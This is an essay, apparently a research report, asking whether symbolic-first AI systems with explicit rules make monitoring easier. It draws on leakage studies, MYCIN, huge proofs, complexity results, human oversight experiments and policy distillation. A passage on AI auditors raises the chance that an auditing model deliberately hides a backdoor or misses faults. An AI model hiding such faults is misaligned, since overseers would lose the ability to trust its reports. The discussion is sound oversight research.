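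Accurate concepts can also carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. A bottleneck version of the car might score `pedestrian` at 0.90 when a man is standing at the kerb and 0.97 when he is leaning into the road. Both scores correctly indicate a pedestrian, but the second part of the model could learn to brake only above 0.95. The man's lean would then determine whether the car brakes, even though the symbol isn't supposed to describe it. This makes it risky to correct a symbol by hand. If an engineer notices that the network missed a man standing still and sets `pedestrian` to 1, the car brakes as if he were about to step out.

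Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Task leakage occurs when the model's version of a concept tells you more about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The lean is an example. Leakage between concepts is similar, except that the extra information is about another concept.

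*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or the answer, so if the model still predicts well, the information must be getting through some other way. Label-free models, which use pretrained networks instead of people to supply the concepts, leaked strongly in these experiments. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

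A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. The basic concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for task leakage, two more elaborate designs scored about 0.1, and the fourth scored 0.002. The fourth design's concepts contain almost no hidden information because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts.

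Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If no concept describes scales, a model without leakage can't reliably recognise reptiles. The paper proposes training the model to answer well even when someone has set every concept to its true value, so that it can use extra information and still respond sensibly to corrections. This would deal with the engineer's problem above but not the monitor's, because a person who reads `pedestrian: 0.97` still can't tell that the man is leaning.

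Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of symbols, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That is true of how the network arrives at its scores, but less true of how the model uses them. A car without leakage would ignore the lean and might drive worse as a result, but an engineer could tell from the list that the lean had not affected the decision to brake.

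## Whether explicit structure stays readable as it grows

Even if every symbol in a system is accurately named, millions of rules may be too many for anyone to read. The argument for easier monitoring depends on people being able to read the structure even when it is as large as the task requires. The car's stopping rule fits on one line, but a system that could hold a conversation, plan a project and do mathematics would need far more rules.

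### Why any capable system might be unreadable

Some AI researchers think that no capable system will be readable, whatever it is made of. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The world is full of facts and patterns that don't follow from one another. Milk goes off in the sun, a whispered remark is usually private, and proofs about whole numbers often use induction.
2. A system that can deal with all of this has to store it somewhere.
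3. Storing it takes a certain amount of space in any format.
4. A capable system will therefore contain millions or billions of rules, or something equivalent, and nobody can read that many.

A simple count supports the third step. A million unrelated yes/no questions have 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, and n bits of memory have only 2^n possible states. A system that can store any of those sets therefore needs at least a million bits, whether it uses rules or connection strengths. As for the fourth step, spending ten seconds on each of Cyc's 30 million assertions would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

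The argument is a good reason not to judge readability from small examples. A causal graph with five nodes is easier to read than a network with 5,000 connections. But if a graph needed a trillion nodes to do the work of a network with a quadrillion connections, it would be a thousand times smaller and still unreadable. Most of its nodes would also have no names, because a learning method would have created them, and things like the hunches that guide a good mathematician are hard to name in English.

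The fourth step is the weakest. People can use a dictionary without reading all of it because they can find an entry and understand it without the others. Similarly, someone monitoring a car needs to read only the rules that affected one decision. So the total number of rules may matter less than how many affect each decision and how much they interact.

### Restricting how a system is built

Advocates of explicit structure reply that readability depends on how people build a system. Engineers who need a secure program usually choose a language and a design that make it easy to prove the program safe, rather than writing it however they like and attempting the proof afterward.

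A long program can be easier to reason about than a short one. A program for the Collatz problem takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it produces 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The program takes only a few lines, and anyone can follow a run of it, but for decades mathematicians failed to prove that it stops for every starting number. By contrast, if a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of repeats, every program written in it will stop, however long it is.

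A related hope is that a learning method could store its concepts in a known format. Even with a billion concepts, engineers could look up any one of them and prove things about the procedure that updates them. They could also keep the system's goals separate from its knowledge, so that the goals could be checked even if the knowledge was too large to read. However, the meaning of a goal such as "don't hit pedestrians" depends on how the system's knowledge defines a pedestrian.

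Existing large programs are some evidence that size is manageable. The Unity game engine, Pixar's image-rendering program RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz are explicit models of some part of the world. They may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but teams can maintain them because they consist of modules, parts that affect one another only in a few specified ways.

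Dividing rules into modules greatly reduces the number of interactions to check. A system with 6,000 rules, about the size of XCON, has nearly 18 million pairs of rules that might interfere with each other. If engineers divide it into 100 modules of 60 rules, they have 177,000 pairs of rules within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules to check, about 1% as many in total.

Still, people designed these simulators for subjects that scientists had already divided into parts, such as optics and the spread of disease. Common sense has no such ready-made division, so a learning method would have to find one, and almost every part might turn out to interact with almost every other.

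### MYCIN's missing reasons

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had only a few hundred rules, so size was not the main obstacle to understanding it. A doctor could also type WHY when the program asked a question to see the rule that needed the answer, and type WHY again to see what that rule was for. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone unusually vulnerable to infection. Typing WHY three times leads to whether the patient's immune system is suppressed, then to whether the patient has received steroids, and finally to which bacteria are causing the meningitis.

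Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, and was surprised by how little these explanations helped. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug collects in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN's rules don't include this reason. Someone who doesn't know it can't tell when to break the rule, as a doctor might if the child would otherwise die.

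The order of a rule's conditions also reflected decisions that the rule didn't explain. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17, so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. But MYCIN tried the rules for a given question in numerical order, which was arbitrary. A trace showed both orders, but not which one was deliberate. According to Clancey, people who hadn't written the rules found them difficult to modify.

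Adding the reasons to the system helps only up to a point, because each reason needs its own explanation. Explaining the tetracycline rule in full soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey addressed this by connecting each rule to a pattern the reader already knows. For bacterial meningitis, he wrote a program that restated the evidence from 40 rules as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

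Learned rules have the same problem. A learning method can show the examples that support a rule as evidence that it works, but those examples don't explain why it works.

Readability also depends on the reader. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what every word of the tetracycline rule meant without understanding why the rule was correct. He had come to think that a system is a "glass box" only relative to the practices of the people who use it. Anyone who claims that a system is readable should therefore specify who can read it and for what purpose.

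### A proof of 200 terabytes

Unlike MYCIN's short but incomplete rules, the proof in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) is complete, but it is far too long to read. It shows that you can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers up to 7,825.

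*The Science of Brute Force* explains the method with an easier problem, which is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c have the same colour. If 1 and 3 are both blue, then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. So 6 must be blue, because 2 + 4 = 6, and then 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red, so this case fails. Five similar cases rule out all the other colourings without trying all 512.

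For the Pythagorean problem, a program split the work into a million cases, then split those into billions. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof is almost 200 terabytes. If each byte were a letter, a fast reader would need about 250,000 years to read it. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

There are still good reasons to trust the result. The program that translates the problem into logic has only 19 lines, so people can check it by hand. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file that anyone can use to rebuild and check the proof, which takes about 29,000 hours of processor time. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), another team rebuilt the proof and confirmed all million cases with a formally verified checker. This took about seven years of processor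 time, spread over many processors.

People can also understand small parts of the proof. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² are both equal to 7,825², so 7,825 can't have either colour. This explains the result clearly, but not why those four numbers are always coloured that way.

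*The Science of Brute Force* argues that for safety questions, knowing the answer matters more than understanding it, if the answer can be trusted. This is reasonable when people know exactly what they want to prove, such as that a railway signal never shows green for two trains on the same track. It is less helpful when they are reading a system to find problems they haven't thought of. The article also suggests that huge proofs can be studied. For example, a checker can list the parts of the original problem that a proof used. For hardware designs this list is often short, from which engineers can see that most of the design was irrelevant to the property they were checking.

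### A network rewritten as a tree

The difference between explicit rules and neural networks is partly in how they are written. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite a network as a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for ReLU networks, a common type.

In that type, each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose a car's network has a single unit that sets the braking force to the car's speed minus the distance to the next obstacle, in suitable units, or to zero if the result is negative. The equivalent tree has one test, which checks whether the speed is greater than the distance. If it is, the car brakes by the difference; otherwise it doesn't brake. With more units, the tree tests whether each one is on or off. After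 these tests, the rest of the network reduces to a single weighted sum, which the tree stores at the end of the branch.

Each extra unit can double the number of branches. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units in a related kind of network are enough to represent a tree with 2^M end points. Ten units could give 1,024 end points, and 300 could give about 10^90. Many combinations may never occur in practice, but *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* names finding and storing all the parts as a challenge.

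Rewriting a network as such a tree doesn't make it readable. The tree would count as symbolic-first, because explicit tests compute its output, and a person with enough time could trace any decision through it. But each test would involve a weighted sum of many inputs, such as thousands of pixels, and the only practical way to find out what the tree does in a new situation would be to run it.

### Which questions have quick answers

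Researchers can compare large systems without relying on anyone's impression by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output: decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks with several layers. A decision diagram is a chart of yes/no tests, and decision trees are a special case. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

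In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the model, and "hard" means no known method is fast in all cases.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular inputs settle the output, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
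| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

The method for the first question shows why decision diagrams do well. Suppose the car's diagram first tests for a red light and then, if there is none, for a pedestrian. In a scene with both, the car stops. A program can find the smallest change that would make it proceed by working backwards from the end of the diagram. From the pedestrian test, it takes one change to reach "proceed". From the red-light test, it takes two, one to reach the pedestrian test and one more to pass it. The program visits each test in the diagram only once, but it can't do the same for a network, which has no such diagram.

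The table supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also show, under some technical assumptions, that questions about deeper networks can be harder to answer than questions about shallow ones. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern single decisions, depend on which questions they chose, and describe the worst case. A good program solved the Pythagorean problem, for example, even though that problem belongs to a class that is hard in general.

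"Fast" in the table is relative to the size of the model, so turning a network into a decision diagram doesn't help if the diagram has 10^90 branches. A large set of explicit rules can also be as hard to query as a network, because even finding out whether an arbitrary logical formula can ever be true is a classic hard problem. Decision diagrams are easier to query because they restrict how the tests fit together, which supports the view that the restrictions matter more than the symbols.

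### Unnecessary conditions

Decision trees are a standard example of a readable model, because the path through the tree seems to explain the decision. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that these paths often contain conditions that don't matter to the decision.

In the car's diagram, for example, if there is a pedestrian but no red light, the path to "stop" reads "no red light, pedestrian". Someone might conclude that the car stopped partly because there was no red light, but it would have stopped if the light had been red too. If the diagram tested for pedestrians first, the path for a red light would have the same problem. If a car had 21 separate reasons to stop and tested for them one after another, its longest path to "stop" would contain 21 conditions, and 20 of them would be unnecessary.

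Izza and colleagues prove that a path through a decision tree can contain any number of conditions beyond those needed to explain its result, even when the tree is as small as possible. They found unnecessary conditions in trees from many learning programs and in textbook examples. They warn that in medicine such conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

A program can remove unnecessary conditions quickly. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), describes a simple test in which the program deletes a condition and checks whether the remaining ones still rule out every path to a different answer. In the example, the only path to "proceed" requires that there be no pedestrian. The pedestrian rules it out, so "no red light" can be removed. The resulting explanation has no unnecessary conditions, but it may not be the shortest possible. Finding the shortest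 one, which the table lists as hard for decision diagrams, is hard even for trees.

So even a small tree may need a second program to explain it properly, because the raw trace can be misleading on its own. The tree's explicit structure makes such a program possible.

### When AI does the reading

A language model can read thousands of lines of code in minutes, and many copies can each read a different module. The difficulty of reading millions of rules is therefore a weaker objection to explicit structure than it was when only people could read them, although a copy that sees only one module could still miss how it interacts with others.

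The hard questions in the table remain hard for AI, because those results apply to any ordinary computer. A well-chosen explicit structure therefore has an advantage even when the reader is an AI. An AI auditor could calculate exactly which changes would flip a decision diagram's output, but for a large network it might only be able to estimate them. But AI may get better at interpreting networks from the inside, which would reduce this advantage.

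People would then have to decide whether to trust the auditor, which is usually a neural network they can't read. This decision is easiest when the auditor finds a fault. If it reports that an expenses program has a backdoor, it can point to the line and give an example of a false claim the program approves. A report that there is no backdoor may offer nothing so simple to check. The Pythagorean problem has the same asymmetry. A computer can check a valid colouring up to 7,824 in a second, but the proof that none exists up to 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes. An auditor might also fail to notice the same faults as the model that wrote the program, or deliberately hide a backdoor.

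For some properties, such as "the program never approves a claim over €500 without a receipt", the auditor could write a formal proof for a small, trusted program to check, much as Lean checks proofs in mathematics. But people would have to think of the property first, and the proof wouldn't show that the receipt was genuine.

For everything else, people would probably rely on the auditor's summary, and a summary can leave out the part that matters. One of MYCIN's rules lists how strongly different levels of protein in the spinal fluid support four types of meningitis. The expert behind the rule summarized it as a level below 40 suggests a viral infection, and a level above 100 suggests a bacterial or fungal one or tuberculosis. This summary is much easier to remember than the full rule, but it doesn't cover a patient whose level is 70, for whom the full rule supports viral and bacterial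 meningitis equally.

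## Whether people catch more errors with a readable model

A readable system makes monitoring easier only if the people who read it catch mistakes they would otherwise have missed. This is the fourth premise of the argument for easier monitoring, and researchers can test it by experiment. But their experiments have measured three different abilities, and only one is much like monitoring.

A passenger who has read the car's stopping rule can predict that the car will stop at a red light. A learner driver can study the rule and apply it without the car's help. Neither has to find a mistake, but someone monitoring the car has to notice, without a hint, that a particular output is wrong, such as a probability of 0.2 for `pedestrian`.

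### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people can correct a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York, most of them with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The simplest formula was

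price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. The apartment had sold for $925,000, so the estimate was fairly close.

In the first three experiments, some people saw either a longer formula with eight inputs or an opaque model said to use eight. The researchers chose the numbers so that both formulas gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment in the test. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from how the model looked, not what it predicted.

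The formula's weakness is that it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it gives a price of $1,516,000. Anyone who could see the formula had enough information to work out why this was too high.

People who saw the short formula were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's output. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input version, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula usually did worse, because they stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

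| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Worse, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Worse, by about 0.35 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-input models only, and no guessing of the model's output | Worse, by about 0.35 |
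| 4, with warning | 403 | A message in red pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference |

These effects are small. If corrections follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that the average person with an opaque model made a bigger correction than about 64% of people with a readable one. Seeing the formula didn't help people correct the unusual prices in any of the four experiments, which matters more for the monitoring argument.

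### Too much to look at

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's output before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those with the short formula guessed the output accurately, so for the three-bathroom apartment the number on their screen was far too high. Those with an opaque model tended to guess lower than the model's output, so their number happened to be closer to a sensible price.

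The second explanation is information overload, meaning that people busy with a formula may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people shown the readable model still did worse, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. The gap disappeared when a warning drew attention to the layout, as one would expect if people had overlooked it. People shown the long formula also made the least accurate estimates on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. They did not directly measure what people were paying attention to.

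It is hard to know how far these results apply to symbolic-first systems. The participants were not experts, they earned a flat fee of at most $2.50, and the model was a sum rather than a set of rules. The three-bathroom apartment had no true price, because nobody had ever sold it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts, or people using decision trees or lists of rules, might behave differently.

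The situation does resemble monitoring in one important way, because people could see facts that the short formula ignored. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* compares this to a classic example of a model that predicts how often people go to the cinema. Someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the model's prediction for that person. A passenger is in the same position if they see a man leaning into the road and the car has no symbol for leaning.

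The study also gives some evidence for readable models. The researchers found the weakness by reading the formula, and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. So the formula helped people who studied it in advance to look for failures, but not people who judged one case after another with it in front of them. Once an engineer has found such a weakness, a program can check for it. One line of code can flag every apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the fourth experiment suggests that people respond well to such flags.

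### Learning from a program that is right

Another group of studies tests whether people can learn from rules a machine has found. They use a standard that the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves with more data, and a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this last criterion makes explanation testable.

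In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues first tested how well people understand short logic programs. They gave 78 students four programs about family relations, with the names of the relations removed. All the students had taken a course in the programming language Prolog. One program defined a relation called `p` with two main rules. X is a `p` of Y if X is Y's parent, or if X is the parent of some Z who is a `p` of Y, so `p` means "ancestor".

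Only 32 of the 78 students worked this out. They correctly answered an average of 5.8 out of 7 questions about the program, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name. By contrast, 54 students recognised "great-grandparent", although one version of that program has eight rules. The ancestor program was probably harder because its second rule refers to itself, so a program's length is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Students who found the right name also did better on the other three programs. This doesn't prove that names help, since understanding a program makes it easier both to name it and to answer questions about it.

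The way rules fit together matters too. Muggleton and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared decision lists with decision sets. In a decision list, each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did, so a reader has to keep the earlier ones in mind. In a decision set, people can read each rule separately. Participants who saw decision sets described what the model did three times as accurately as those who saw decision lists.

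In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the rule that a learning program called Metagol had found. This is good evidence that people can learn from a readable program. But the rule was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

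### When explanations do harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that correct rules can also make people worse at a task. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands so that participants wouldn't rely on what they already knew. A program learned how to win, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. For example, to win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one pair.

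The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, half of whom saw explanations while they practised. The explanations made no clear difference when a player could win in one move. They helped people when a win took two moves (p = 0.028) and hindered them when it took three (p = 0.005), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect.

Ai and colleagues explain this with two conditions. The first concerns how many possible strategies a learner has to consider. If there are m templates for rules, p basic symbols and at most j conditions in each rule, they put the number of possible programs with n rules at

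m^n · p^((1+j)n).

In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules allow about 1,000 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. The researchers inferred from the strategies participants described afterwards that the online participants could cope with two rules and that a small group of students could cope with four. The strategy for winning in three moves needs seven rules. When a strategy exceeds the limit, the researchers expect people to learn only part of it and to play worse than if they had worked it out for themselves.

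The second condition is that following the explanation takes less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules. Counting pairs is a useful shortcut when a win takes two moves, because the player can look at one position instead of imagining every reply. It saves no effort when the player can win immediately. According to Ai and colleagues, an explanation that offers no shortcut doesn't help, and one that is also too complex does harm.

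This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same experiment they used to support it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. The participants also had to remember the rules after practice, whereas someone monitoring a car could keep them on a screen. The harm may therefore be smaller in monitoring, although the apartment experiments show that people can overlook a problem even when they can see the whole formula.

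### Teaching order and longer explanations

Later studies give less reason to expect explanations to help much. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people to sort fruit by weight with a balance scale. Some first learned to merge two sorted rows of fruit, a step in an efficient sorting method, and others learned to sort first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging based on machine-learned rules. Among the 79 people in the analysis, those who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores in either task.

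The explanations may have changed how people sorted. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, seven used a method like quicksort (a fast standard algorithm) at least once in training, and 13 did so in the final test. But the researchers compared many methods across four small groups, so a change like this could easily appear somewhere by chance.

In these studies, people wrote the explanations or the templates for them. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations instead. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test divides the possible faults into two equal groups. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

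A program learned this strategy, and language models explained it in ordinary English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 saw these explanations, 42 saw short ones by an expert, and 40 saw none. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. Among the 56 people who did well on their first attempt, the expert's explanations seemed to help with circuits, by about one standard deviation compared with no explanation. The language models' explanations didn't help even this group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it involves few people, so it only suggests that shorter explanations are better.

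The language models were also poor judges of explanations. They rated the new explanations above the hand-written templates from the earlier studies, even though the new ones taught people nothing measurable. Some highly rated explanations were wrong because they ignored how the circuit was wired, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. This is a problem for using an AI to summarise a large set of rules for people, because another AI could rate a summary highly even if it is wrong or useless to its readers.

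### Watching an agent work

Recent studies of AI agents more closely resemble everyday monitoring. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a detailed list of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

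In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes obviously broken, and sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Both studies used agents built on language models, and a symbolic-first system would give a more faithful trace. But people also missed errors they could have found by checking the work itself, and a better trace wouldn't necessarily help them catch those.

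None of these experiments tests people or AI monitors on a symbolic-first system of realistic size, and studies that do are hard to find. The readable models were a formula with at most eight inputs and programs with a handful of rules. A direct test could use something like PoE-World's 4,000-line model of Montezuma's Revenge. Two groups would check the same predictions, some of them wrong, but only one would see which small programs had produced each prediction. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejected every prediction would miss no errors.

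AI monitors could take the same test and might do better than people, since information overload may affect them much less. The results for people are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI monitor would catch more errors with a readable system than with an opaque one.

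## What explicit structure costs or gains in performance

The last premise of the argument for easier monitoring is that symbolic-first systems perform well enough for someone to build them. Many people doubt this because they expect a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The trade-off on a given task is the best model's score minus the best readable model's score. If the best network makes a car stop correctly in 99% of situations and the best readable model does so in 97%, the trade-off is two percentage points, and the readable model makes three times as many mistakes.

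### Tables, pictures and conversations

Rudin's claim that readable models often lose little accuracy applies best to tables of meaningful data. If many different models fit such data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In one of Rudin's examples, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. A complicated model can't do much better here, because a few columns of data about a person leave much of their future undetermined.

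With images, a network has to read the pixels before the rules can be applied, so how much explicit structure helps or hurts performance depends on how much of the task is left for the rules. In the rsbench experiments, DeepProbLog gave better answers than an ordinary network on addition but worse ones on traffic scenes, probably because reading the image was the harder part there.

Explicit structure is difficult to apply to open-ended language because nobody can list in advance what will matter. Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is late and that she is flying home tomorrow. A rule that receives only `late_delivery` might promise the parcel by Friday, while a language model could notice the flight and offer a refund. RLIE's weighted rules did well on text, but only on yes/no questions about it. Direct measurements of how much explicit structure hurts performance in conversation are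 hard to find, since no symbolic-first system comes close to holding a general conversation.

### Copying a network into a tree

Control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk, lie somewhere in between. The inputs are meaningful numbers, such as angles and speeds, but the best controllers are usually neural networks. In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for copying such a network into a decision tree:

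1. The network controls the robot and records each situation with the action it chose.
2. A standard program fits a small tree to these records.
3. The tree takes over the controls, and the network labels each new situation with the action it would have chosen.
4. The program fits a new tree to all the records so far, and the process returns to step 3.

The third step matters because an imperfect tree gets into situations that the network would have avoided. A tree that lets a car drift towards the kerb must be trained on examples of steering back, and a network that never drifts doesn't provide any.

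VIPER also gives each situation s a weight of

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network expects from there and min Q(s, a) is what it would expect after the worst possible action. On an empty road, the worst action might be to brake for no reason, which costs little. In front of a pedestrian, the worst action is very costly, so the tree uses more of its few tests to get that situation right.

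Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used this method and two simpler ones to produce about 40,000 small controllers, including trees, weighted sums and tiny networks. On simple control tasks, these almost always matched the original network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell well short on average, even though the Atari controllers received the positions of objects instead of pixels. No type of controller was best on every task. The best compromise between size and score was a tree for Pong and a small network for landing a spacecraft. None of the small controllers could solve Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers.

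Some results are more favourable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a method whose trees perform as well as the networks they copy. But Ringer and Tokic (2026) applied that method to ten tasks in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, with up to 1,024 end points per tree, and the results depended heavily on the task. The table shows results for six of the tasks, and higher scores are better.

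| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree did better than its teacher at landing, perhaps because the network had overfitted and the simpler copy generalised better. The trees for the running and walking robots might improve with more end points, but they would also be harder to read. A tree with 1,024 end points is already far from readable, so Ringer and Tokic also tested the effect of removing branches. They cut the pole-balancing tree to six end points without hurting its performance. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, cutting the tree from 1,024 end points to 32 lowered the score from 237 to 206, although scores varied a lot from one landing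 to the next.

### Does a coding agent need an explicit model?

An agent can also write down the rules of its environment as it discovers them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score for a completed level is based on dividing the number of actions a typical person needs by the number the agent used, then squaring the result. An agent that takes 40 actions where a typical person needs 20 gets (20/40)² = 25%.

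Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether explicit models help in these games. Rodionov works at SingularityNET, the organisation behind Hyperon, and had already built an agent that combined several kinds of structure. The new experiment added them one at a time:

- The text agent keeps a written description of the rules it has worked out.
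- The program agent also maintains code that simulates the game and plans moves, in whatever form it likes.
- The simplification agent also gets regular requests to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verification agent also gets a fixed format for its code and test programs that replay every recorded action. The predicted screen has to match the real one in every cell.

All four agents could run Python, so even the text agent could write throwaway scripts. In each, a language model chose the moves and could ignore its own simulator. They are therefore not symbolic-first by this report's test, but comparing them still shows how much an explicit model contributes.

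Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The first number in each cell is the average score out of 100, and the second is the computation used, in millions of tokens weighted by price.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.2 / 81 | 33.5 / 66 | 30.6 / 127 | 39.2 / 148 |
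| gpt-5.4, extra high | 40.7 / 98 | 44.7 / 104 | 53.1 / 177 | 53.7 / 204 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.9 / 63 | 51.2 / 54 | 58.4 / 138 | 65.6 / 205 |
| gpt-5.5, extra high | 72.5 / 68 | 69.7 / 74 | 73.1 / 163 | 74.8 / 222 |

The verification agent came first every time, but its lead over the simplification agent ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points, and it used between 1.8 and 3.3 times as much computation as the text agent. Requiring a program without any checks did not clearly help. With gpt-5.5, the text agent beat the program agent at both levels of effort, and Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator distracted the agent from playing. A better model and more effort raised the average score of the four agents from 34 to 73, a bigger difference than most of the structure made, as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict.

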